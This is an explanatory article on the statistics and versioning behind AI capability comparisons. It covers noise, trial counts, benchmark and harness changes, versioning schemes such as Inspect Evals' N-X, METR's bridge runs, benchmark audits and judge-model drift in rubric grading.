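# Noise floors, trial counts and versioned rubrics in AI capability comparisons

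## What a capability comparison claims and how it can be wrong

A capability comparison is a claim that one AI model, or one setting of a model, does better than another on a set of tasks. Developers publish them when they launch a model, researchers use them to decide whether a new method works, and buyers use them to choose a product. Most are two percentages from a benchmark, a fixed collection of problems with a way of scoring the answers.

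Suppose model A passes 355 of the 500 tasks in a benchmark (71%) and model B passes 345 (69%). Whether this ten-task gap supports the claim that A is more capable depends on how the evaluators obtained the two scores and what they mean by "more capable".

### What goes into a score

A task is one problem with its inputs, environment and test of success, such as a bug in a code repository together with the tests that a correct fix must pass. A trial is one independent attempt by one system at one task. A run consists of one trial for each task in the set, so a run here has 500 trials.

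The harness is the software and infrastructure that give the model its tasks, tools, limits and machine, and collect its output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* splits this into an evaluation harness, which runs the test from end to end, and an agent harness, which lets the model call tools and act over many steps. Evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the agent harness together. The 71% is therefore A's score in a particular harness, and another harness might have produced a different score.

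The grader applies the test of success and may be a program, a person or a judge model (a language model that scores other models' output). When no program can check the answer, as with an essay or a research summary, the grader uses a rubric, which is a written list of criteria and point values.

Scores of this kind usually estimate pass@1, the probability that a system passes a task on a single attempt, averaged over the tasks. One run gives a rough estimate, and more runs make it more precise.

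### Standard error and confidence interval

The mean score is the average of the task scores. A model that passes 355 of 500 tasks scores 0.71. If the evaluators run four trials per task, they first average the trials within each task, so three passes out of four count as 0.75, and then average over the tasks.

That mean would have been slightly different if the model had answered again, or if the benchmark had contained a different 500 tasks of the same kind. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For pass-or-fail tasks with one trial each, it equals the square root of p(1 − p)/N, where p is the mean score and N is the number of tasks. For A this is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 500) = 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of N, halving it takes four times as many tasks, or 2,000 here.

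Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calculates a 95% confidence interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. That gives 67.0% to 75.0% for A and 64.9% to 73.1% for B. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times with fresh tasks, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the model's average over the "question universe", Anthropic's term for all tasks of that kind.

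The difference between two scores has its own standard error. If the two scores were independent, it would be √(2.03² + 2.07²) = 2.9 points, and the interval for A's lead would run from −3.7 to +7.7. A paired comparison, which uses the score difference on each task, usually has a smaller standard error because similar models tend to fail the same tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and gives the rule of thumb that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference is about as large as that of one model's score. By that rule, the interval for A's lead runs from −2.0 to +6.0, and two equally good models would differ by two points or more, in either direction, about one time in three.

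### Chance, unequal conditions and a changed measure

The standard error accounts only for chance, which is one of the ways the headline claim can be wrong. Chance has two sources. The same system can answer the same task differently on different trials (prediction noise), and the benchmark could have used a different, equally good sample of tasks (data noise). Running more trials on the same tasks reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

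Two extreme versions of model A show why. If A is perfectly consistent and passes the same 355 tasks every time, ten runs all score 71%, and the standard error stays at 2.0 points because all of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. If A instead has a 71% chance of success on each trial of every task, running ten trials per task reduces the standard error from 2.0 points to 0.6. Real systems fall somewhere between. Wang found that in paired comparisons, prediction noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of tasks, so extra trials are often worth running, though his data come only from tests that mark an answer right or wrong.

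A comparison can also be wrong because the models were tested under unequal conditions. Suppose that B's harness stopped each trial after thirty minutes and A's after an hour. If ten of B's trials ran out of time on tasks that B would otherwise have finished, the time limit explains the entire gap. Prompts, tools, token budgets, reasoning effort and the company that serves the model can also differ. Providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

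"Equal conditions" are hard to define. The same guide requires identical scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, but is less strict about how the models produce their answers. If a prompt suits model A and confuses model B, the results are weak evidence of what B can do. Evaluators should hold the prompt constant if they want to know how two models respond to it, but they may have to tune it separately for each model to find each one's best performance. The fairness of the comparison then depends on how much effort they put into tuning the prompt for the weaker-looking model.

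Readers can seldom tell which of these conditions applied. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) was prompted by this problem, in which two papers report different numbers for the same benchmark and model name, and readers can't find out why from the published material. On a disclosure scale from 0 to 1, its eight agent benchmark papers averaged 0.38, and its four older, static benchmark papers averaged 0.66. The study is a small pilot, and it scores what the papers disclose rather than how well anyone ran the tests.

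*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger set of about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. It found that 96.5% of the reported combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Those cases are a small share of the data and may not be typical, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs. Still, a two-point lead is smaller than disagreements of that size.

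The measure can also change between the two scores, and the percentages alone would not show it. Suppose ten of the 500 tasks had faulty tests that rejected correct answers, and the maintainers fixed the tests after B's run but before A's. If B's answers to all ten had been correct, B would score 71% on the repaired benchmark, the same as A.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that the reports on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 both used an early variant of a virology test, with a slightly different question set from the final version. Comparing either score with one from the final version means comparing results from two different tests with the same name. The model behind a name can also change. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI cautions that its comparison values for earlier models come from the latest versions of those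 models and may differ from the values it published at launch.

More trials don't correct for setting the wrong time limit or using two versions of a benchmark. With either problem, a hundred runs produce a narrow interval around the wrong difference.

### Better on these tasks, on this kind of task, or for this use

Even when the measurement is flawless, "more capable" can mean different things. The most modest reading is that A does better than B on these 500 tasks. To support that claim, evaluators need equal conditions, an unchanged measure and enough trials to average out the prediction noise. Data noise doesn't matter, because the claim covers only these tasks. Wang gives the example of a driving-theory test with a published set of questions, where the goal is to know those questions.

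Most readers take the headline more broadly, to mean that A does better on tasks of this kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has formalised the distinction in AI 800-3, which NIST's *New Report* (2026) summarises. NIST calls performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because they include the uncertainty from selecting the questions. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models, some pairs could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

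The wider claim needs scores for each task, an interval that includes data noise, and an account of where the tasks came from. That account is often weak. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their tasks, while 27.0% relied partly on conveniently available data and another 12.3% relied on it entirely. Such samples can have a hidden bias. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them would not predict performance with larger numbers. The standard error does not reflect this bias, because it is calculated as if the tasks were a random sample.

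The most ambitious reading of a comparison is that A is the better choice for a given use, such as answering a company's customers or repairing its software. To support this, evaluators need evidence that the benchmark resembles the work. This is part of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and that 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity. A benchmark's criteria for success can also differ from what is best for the user. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and served the customer better than the expected solution, but failed the task as written.

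A claim about use also requires knowing how people will use the output, because that alone can reverse a ranking. The consistent version of A always passes the same 355 tasks. If B instead has a 69% chance of passing any task on any trial, a user who can make three attempts and recognise a good answer gets at least one success on 71% of tasks with A and 97% with B. A user who needs all three attempts to succeed gets that on 71% of tasks with A and 33% with B. For k attempts, evaluators call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k. A's two-point lead in pass@1 doesn't show which model is ahead on either. The choice also depends on price, speed and the consequences of a mistake, none of which a benchmark score measures.

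### From single runs to error bars

Reporting one run made sense for earlier machine-learning models, such as classifiers, which typically give one best prediction for each input and so have little prediction noise. The practice has continued with language models, even though they sample their answers. The leaderboard data that Wang used for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs from public repositories, contain only one answer per task. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, observes that evaluation pipelines often treat language models as deterministic.

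Bean and colleagues reviewed articles from 2018 to 2024 and found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results. Some developers did report intervals. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 report gave intervals of around 7 points either side in one table, but as Wang points out, a difference between two such scores must exceed about 10 points to be significant under that method, and many of the differences in the table did not.

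The recent call for error bars dates largely from November 2024, when Miller (2024) explained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* how to treat evaluations as experiments. Within a year, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argued in *Position* that the usual formulas suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but fail on those with fewer than a few hundred. Developers still report uncertainty inconsistently. Of three developers' reports that used the virology test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's gave confidence intervals, but the reports for o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4 did not.

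Public bodies then began issuing guidance. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". By July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was advising evaluators to run several trials per task and report standard errors or intervals with their results.

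### The order of work

Evaluators can guard against all of these failures if they take the steps in an order that lets each one build on the last. The first step is to decide which claim the comparison is meant to support.

1. Freeze the tasks, the rubric and the grader, and give each a version number, so that both models face the same measure.
2. Check the setup with small runs. Read the transcripts for timeouts, misread instructions and shortcuts such as a solution file left in the environment. Any tuning of prompts belongs here, on tasks kept apart from the final set; the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts tuning on the reported tasks among the most common and consequential mistakes.
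3. Measure the noise by giving the same system the same tasks several times. A faulty setup would distort this measurement, which is why the check comes first.
4. Plan the numbers of tasks and trials from the measured noise, and write down the analysis before the final runs begin.
5. Analyse the difference between the systems task by task, with an interval around it.
6. Decide by the standard set in the plan. "These data cannot separate A from B" is a legitimate decision, and for a lead of ten tasks in 500, with one run each, it is the likely one.
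7. Report the difference and its interval along with the versions, settings and number of trials, so that someone else can repeat the comparison.

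## Fixing and versioning the task set

Keeping the tasks the same for both models is easy when one team runs both in the same week, but harder when one model's score is six months old, because maintainers keep repairing, extending and trimming their benchmarks. A task set therefore needs a version number that changes whenever an edit makes new scores no longer comparable with old ones.

### What to freeze

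The frozen set lists the tasks, along with any that the evaluators left out and why. It also fixes each task's text and surrounding prompt, the success tests, the time and token limits, and the environment image, a stored copy of the software on the machine where each trial starts. The image matters because a success test can fail for reasons unrelated to the answer. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail just because the evaluator used a different operating system or Python version.

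Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* is an example of a full definition. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians, run by the research group Epoch AI. The model can use up to 1,000,000 tokens on a problem, but the harness forces it to answer once it reaches 660,000. It submits its answer as a short program that must finish within 30 seconds. The prompt names eight code libraries with their exact version numbers. Epoch normally reports scores only on the private problems, which leaves out twelve that it has published.

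A benchmark's name conveys almost none of this. In 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into an index, used three versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Until June the company ran 44 tasks, with at most 100 rounds of planning and action and a million input tokens per trial. From June it ran 89 tasks, with up to 250 rounds and no token limit. In September it moved to 66 harder tasks and a different agent harness. Terminal-Bench scores from the spring and autumn therefore measure different things.

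The same trials can produce very different scores depending on the scoring rule. Artificial Analysis scores AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows, in two ways. GPT-6 Astra gets 68.5% when each task earns credit for the share of its objectives that the model completes, with zero for breaking a rule. It gets 41.6% when a task counts only if the model completes every objective without breaking a rule.

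Two teams can also build the same benchmark differently. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe running leading models on part of each new version of a published benchmark before adding it to a shared collection. They look for results within 5% of the original. Larger deviations are fairly common, because the original authors often don't publish settings such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. A version that passes this check could still differ from the original by more than the two-point lead in the earlier example.

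### The N-X scheme

Inspect Evals, the collection that Abbas and her colleagues maintain, now has more than 200 benchmarks. They run on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework. In Inspect, "task" means a whole benchmark, so "task version" means the version of a benchmark. Under the rules in Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, every benchmark has a version made up of a number N and a letter X, such as 3-A.

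N is the comparability version. The maintainers raise it whenever a change could make the same model's results non-comparable, and they don't need to show that any score has moved. Such changes include bug fixes that affect results, changes to the scoring, data or prompt, and new values for settings that influence the model's behaviour.

X, the letter in a version such as 3-A, tracks the interface, which is the set of commands and options people use to start the benchmark. Renaming an option from `max_toks` to `max_tokens` raises X because old commands stop working. Adding a `shuffle` option also raises X, because commands that use it would fail on the old version. Scores from 3-A and 3-B are comparable, but scores from 3-A and 4-A may not be.

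Neither part of the version label ever goes back to an earlier value. 1-C can become 2-C, or 2-D if the interface changes at the same time, but never 2-A. The maintainers must explain each new version in the benchmark's changelog.

The log of each run records N as `task_version`, along with the full version, the letter, and the versions of the Inspect and Inspect Evals software packages. The Inspect Evals package version is a poor substitute for N. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, fixing a benchmark's scorer counts as a patch, the smallest kind of release, even though it may change every score on that benchmark. Removing a benchmark counts as a major release, although it doesn't affect scores on the others.

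### A longer time limit in MLE-Bench

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example using MLE-Bench, a benchmark in which models enter machine-learning competitions. An evaluator runs GPT-4o on version 3-A, and it makes a valid submission in 90.9% of the competitions. The evaluator then upgrades the software and runs GPT-5, which scores 95.5%. The maintainers note that these scores are illustrative, so they aren't evidence about either model.

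The maintainers introduced 4-B on 26 February 2026, a week after 3-A. They raised the time limit to six minutes, let users set the CPU and memory, and changed how the data downloads. Under the scheme's rules, the longer time limit raises N and the new options raise X.

GPT-5 therefore had more time than GPT-4o, which could explain some or all of its 4.6-point lead. One log lists comparability version 3 and the other lists version 4, and the changelog gives the reason for the change. Chance could also explain the lead, because the example's standard errors of 6.1 and 4.4 points give a standard error of about 7.5 points for the difference if the two runs are independent.

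A matching version number N is necessary for equal conditions but doesn't guarantee them. Because 4-B lets users choose the CPU and memory, two runs can both record version 4 and still use machines of different power. Evaluators need to compare the CPU and memory settings as well as the version.

### Reruns and bridge runs

The Inspect Evals maintainers offer two remedies when N has changed. One is to backfill by rerunning the old models on the new version. In their example, whose figures are also illustrative, GPT-4o scores 92.0% on version 4, so GPT-5's lead shrinks to 3.5 points. The other is to freeze the version and run the new model on the old version. GPT-5 scores 94.0% on version 3 and leads by 3.1 points.

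Backfilling applies the corrections to every model, but its cost grows with the number of old models, and agent benchmarks are expensive to run. It is also sometimes impossible. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models when it revised its tasks in January 2026. Some models were no longer publicly available, and others needed major changes to the software that lets them call tools. METR also skipped models that were well behind the best of their time, because they were unlikely to affect the trend.

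Freezing the task set requires new trials only for the new model, so it saves many trials when there are many old scores. But every known error stays in the measurement, and the old version has to keep working. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* describes how to recover 3-A by finding the edit that introduced 4-B, installing the code from just before it, and confirming the version number. This recovers the code but not the outside resources it depends on. The maintainers had created 3-A itself because one of the competitions was no longer available.

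A new time limit or a reworded task requires new trials. If only the success test changed, evaluators can regrade the saved outputs. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that slow but correct code was failing because of its 60-second limit for checking answers to SciCode, a coding benchmark. It raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the answers. If only the analysis changed, evaluators can recalculate the results from the saved scores. They should therefore keep every output and every task-level score.

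A bridge run scores the same models on both versions of the task set. Since the models haven't changed, any shift in scores beyond the noise comes from the revision. Evaluators can cautiously adjust the old scores if all the bridge models shift by about the same amount, but no single adjustment will work if the shifts differ.

METR's January revision, called Time Horizon 1.1, included a careful set of bridge runs. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR was changing its tasks and also moving from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, so it tested the two changes separately. For three models, it published horizons for all four combinations:

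| Time horizon in minutes (METR) | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changes from the first column to the last, while o3's rises by about a quarter and GPT-4o's falls by almost half, so no single conversion factor fits all three. The new tasks account for o3's gain, since its horizon fell when METR changed only the software.

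These horizons are imprecise, and the confidence interval for o3's 94 minutes runs from 49 to 171. METR therefore also compared five models' results on the old tasks under the two harnesses, task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. Changing the harness can thus favour some models over others even when the tasks stay the same.

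Bridge runs are only possible while the old models are still available. METR ran two older models, o1-preview and a version of GPT-4, on its new tasks before the models were withdrawn, although it had to use the old software.

### How far revisions move scores

Time Horizon 1.1 expanded METR's set from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or estimated human completion time of 53. It generally removed or changed tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily score well without doing the work. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320, while the time horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

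Mixing the two versions could reverse a ranking. On the old version, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, compared with 138 for its predecessor, GPT-5. METR's January release gave GPT-5 a new estimate of 214 minutes but did not re-estimate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so comparing each model's latest figure would put GPT-5 ahead.

An index that combines several benchmarks changes even more often, because its publisher can revise, replace or reweight any of them. Artificial Analysis lists nine versions of its Intelligence Index for 2026, up to version 5.0.1 in November. With the first of these, in January, the top score fell from 73 to 50 (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*), although no model had become worse.

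On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63. In September, on version 4.3, it gave the same model 51 and GPT-6 Astra 53. Comparing Astra's 53 with the August score would put Astra ten points behind Opus 5, although it was two points ahead on the same version. The August update was minor and moved most models by less than a point, but one model gained 2.7, more than Astra's two-point lead.

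Artificial Analysis moves all its published scores to each new version, so the models in its current table are comparable with one another. Readers may still compare current scores with older ones that people have copied into articles, launch announcements and slides, so an index score needs its version number wherever it appears.

Corrections to a single benchmark can also be large. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, after a human review, Epoch released version 2, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

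*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's second-hand summary of Epoch's statements, reports that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar. Errors can distort the gaps between models even when they don't change the ranking. Suppose 40% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, so that a correct solution to any of those problems scores zero. A model that can solve 90% of the problems will score 54%, and one that can solve 30% will score 18%. The stronger model still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 60 points to 36.

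OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks and found many faulty tasks in both. The first was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. OpenAI picked out the 138 that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs and had at least six software engineers review each one. It found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description didn't. For example, one test passed only if the fix contained a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

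The 59.4% applies only to those 138 tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training. In February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, advised other developers to do the same and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

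OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and advises developers to examine results on it carefully. The difference of 49 tasks between the two reviews shows that a list of known errors depends on who reviews the tasks.

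### Correcting errors or keeping the series

Maintainers who find errors in a task set have to choose between accuracy and continuity. Leaving the errors in makes every new score wrong in a way they already understand, but after a correction, old scores can no longer be compared with new ones unless someone reruns the old models.

Which version to use depends on the claim. To compare two models that are both still available, evaluators should run both on the corrected version, since the old scores no longer matter. A claim about progress over several years is harder to protect from changes to the task set. METR's revision shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them, but it judged the better tasks to be worth this slight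 change in what it was measuring.

To estimate the full trend since 2019, METR had to combine its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before the revision. This is only weak evidence that the revision made no difference, because both trends use the same estimates for the first three models.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lets readers choose the old series or the new one and includes a dated list of updates. Keeping the two separate is better than joining them into one line, because readers can't mistake a jump caused by the revision for progress. But METR doesn't provide new scores on the old tasks, so the old series ends with models from November 2025.

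Errors in the analysis are easier to correct. METR calculates each horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. In March 2026 it removed a term that had made these curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones (METR, 2026). It needed no new trials, so METR could correct every model. But the series kept the name Time Horizon 1.1, even though its figures from February and April are not comparable. The N-X scheme would have marked the correction by raising N, but METR doesn't use it, so readers have to check the date of each figure.

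Maintainers can limit the disruption by making corrections in batches. Epoch warned its readers in May, then finished its review and released all the corrections together in June, keeping version 1 available. FrontierMath scores therefore have one break in comparability instead of the dozens that a series of small fixes would have produced.

### Dropping tasks after seeing the scores

The choice of which tasks to inspect for faults can favour one model, even if every task removed is broken.

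In the earlier example, A passed 355 of 500 tasks and B passed 345. Suppose the evaluators inspect only the tasks that A failed and remove 30 broken ones, 12 of which B had passed. A keeps all its passes and now scores 355 out of 470 (75.5%), while B scores 333 (70.9%), so A's lead grows from 2.0 points to 4.7. If the evaluators instead inspect only B's failures and remove 30 broken tasks, 12 of which A had passed, B leads with 345 out of 470 (73.4%) to A's 343 (73.0%).

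Models can pass broken tasks. The best pass rate that OpenAI cites for SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failures. Even if all of those failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks in the lower count. It may have guessed what the tests checked for or remembered the original fix. Tests can also be lax enough to accept incomplete work. In the engineers' review, this was the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

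Evaluators who inspect only failures will miss lax tests on the tasks that a model passed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has this limitation because it covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with. It is good evidence that the tests for many of those tasks rejected correct solutions, but it can't show how often the tests for the remaining tasks accepted incorrect ones.

Excluding tasks for a seemingly good reason can affect one model far more than the rest. METR recalculated its horizons without the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of the set. Most models' 50% horizons moved by no more than 5% to 10%, some up and some down. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done very well on a few public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects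 that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can matter. METR also considers it reasonable to use only the private tasks, so an evaluator who saw both results before choosing could have defended whichever one they preferred.

The safest approach is to define a broken task before the final runs, then inspect every task or a random sample. Reviewers should judge each task from its description, tests and reference solution, without knowing which models passed it. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro formed an independent view this way before looking at the models' attempts, though the filter that chose their tasks had already used those attempts. Exclusions unrelated to scores, such as the MLE-Bench competition that was no longer available, carry less risk.

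Evaluators sometimes discover a fault in a task only after scoring. They should then apply the same test for that fault to every task, including those that both models passed, and report the comparison with and without the removed tasks.

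## Versioning the rubric and the grader

When a program checks the answers, evaluators can freeze it along with the tasks. A judge model is harder to freeze because its provider can replace or withdraw it. Small changes to its instructions can also change its scores. The grader therefore needs its own version number.

### One record for the whole grader

A judge model's score depends on the rubric text, the point weights, the model itself, the prompt around the rubric, the sampling settings and the parser that extracts the score from the judge's reply. Changing any of these can change the score even when the output being graded is the same. Evaluators should treat them as one measuring instrument with one version record.

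*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested twelve judge models on student essays, including practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The table shows how one of those judges could be recorded, using the study's settings and an invented version number.

| Part of the grader | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Rubric text | The five official ENEM competencies, in Portuguese, stored in full |
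| Point weights | 0 to 200 for each competency in steps of 40, for a total of 0 to 1,000 |
| Judge model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock, with its full identifier |
| Judge prompt | Asks for the scores in a compact structured format; stored in full |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 100 tokens, three scorings per essay |
| Parser | Reads the five scores and moves any that are off the scale to the nearest allowed value, or to the lower one if halfway |
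| Comparability version | 1 |

Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the grader must change the version number to 2, under the same rule used to raise N in the N-X scheme. Sunkavalli found that this replacement lowered the average score of the same essays by 133 points.

Changing a rubric's point weights can reverse a ranking even if every judgement stays the same. Suppose a rubric for research summaries gives 6 points for accuracy, 2 for sources and 2 for clarity. Model A earns 90% of the accuracy points, 60% of the source points and 80% of the clarity points, while model B earns 80% of each. A scores 8.2 and B scores 8.0. If the evaluators change the weights to 4, 4 and 2, A drops to 7.6 and B stays at 8.0.

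A rubric needs a new version even when it is reworded without changing its meaning. Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges use a paraphrased rubric and checked whether their order from harshest to most lenient stayed the same. In Portuguese it mostly did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.89, meaning 3 of the 55 pairs of judges swapped places. In English the correlation was 0.56, meaning about 12 pairs swapped.

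Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 had little effect on how harsh the judges were, moving each judge's average by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. But it removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, so the record should include the temperature to show how consistent the scores should be.

The parser needs a rule for replies it can't read, and this rule can affect the results. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had two judges debate which of two answers was better. If the parser couldn't read a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for answer A. If it couldn't read a later reply, it kept the previous vote. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. The team had not saved the raw replies or counted the unreadable ones, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain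 came from the debate and how much from the parser.

Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the parser's success rate and fallback rule, and saving the judge's raw replies. Evaluators who save the replies can also correct the parser and rerun it on them without calling the judge again.

### How far judges differ

Sunkavalli's audit covered 2,377 essays, of which 977 were ENEM essays and 1,400 were English essays that two trained raters had each scored. The twelve judges came from four providers and scored every ENEM essay three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data.

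The audit measured each judge's severity, which is how far its average score was from the average human score. On ENEM's 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points higher than the human graders, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by no more than 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will have a wider spread than two people, but after Sunkavalli allowed for this, the judges' severity still varied about 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

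Evaluators often choose a judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores, but correlation would not have revealed these differences. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so a judge that takes 200 points off every essay can correlate with human scores as well as one that takes off none.

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer judges from the same providers. The table gives the shift in the average ENEM score and the change in agreement with human scores. Agreement is measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

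| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Change in agreement (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts in score were larger than chance would explain. They went in both directions, so evaluators can't assume that a newer judge is stricter. Because Sunkavalli used the judges through Amazon's cloud service, part of each shift could come from how Amazon ran the models.

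Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by running fixed copies of models that anyone can download, with older and newer versions scoring the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 was worse, giving 93% of the proposals the same score. Replacing version 3.1 with it changed 59% of the top-rated 30% of proposals. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so its explanations would not have revealed the fault.

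Having the same judge score both models removes some of this risk, because a constant offset cancels out of the difference. But a judge's severity can depend on the quality of the work. On two of the four sets of English essays, all 11 judges were harsher on better essays, relative to the human raters. A judge like this would understate a stronger model's lead. On another set, the typical judge showed the opposite pattern, so evaluators have to check how their judge's severity varies with quality on their own tasks.

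One of Sunkavalli's two failed predictions was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with humans. The correction swapped 16 pairs of judges in the ranking, but the largest swap was 0.029 on the agreement scale, far below the 0.107 that chance could produce. Smaller effects may exist, since the test could only detect swaps of more than about 0.11.

The other failed prediction was "silent drift", in which a new version changes a judge's severity but not its agreement with human scores. Agreement changed in four of the five comparisons. Evaluators who track agreement may therefore notice that a judge has changed, but they won't learn whether its scores rose or fell, or by how much.

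Repeated scoring made the results consistent but not accurate. Sunkavalli measured how well each judge would reproduce its own scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine judges reached 0.80 with one score per essay, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English sets, even the best judge's typical error was at least as large as the disagreement between the two trained raters. Averaging more scores doesn't remove a consistent error, such as a judge always scoring 100 points too low.

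Human scores can be used to correct part of the error. When Sunkavalli adjusted each judge's scores by its average offset on 100 human-scored essays, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges also ranked the essays differently from the human scorers.

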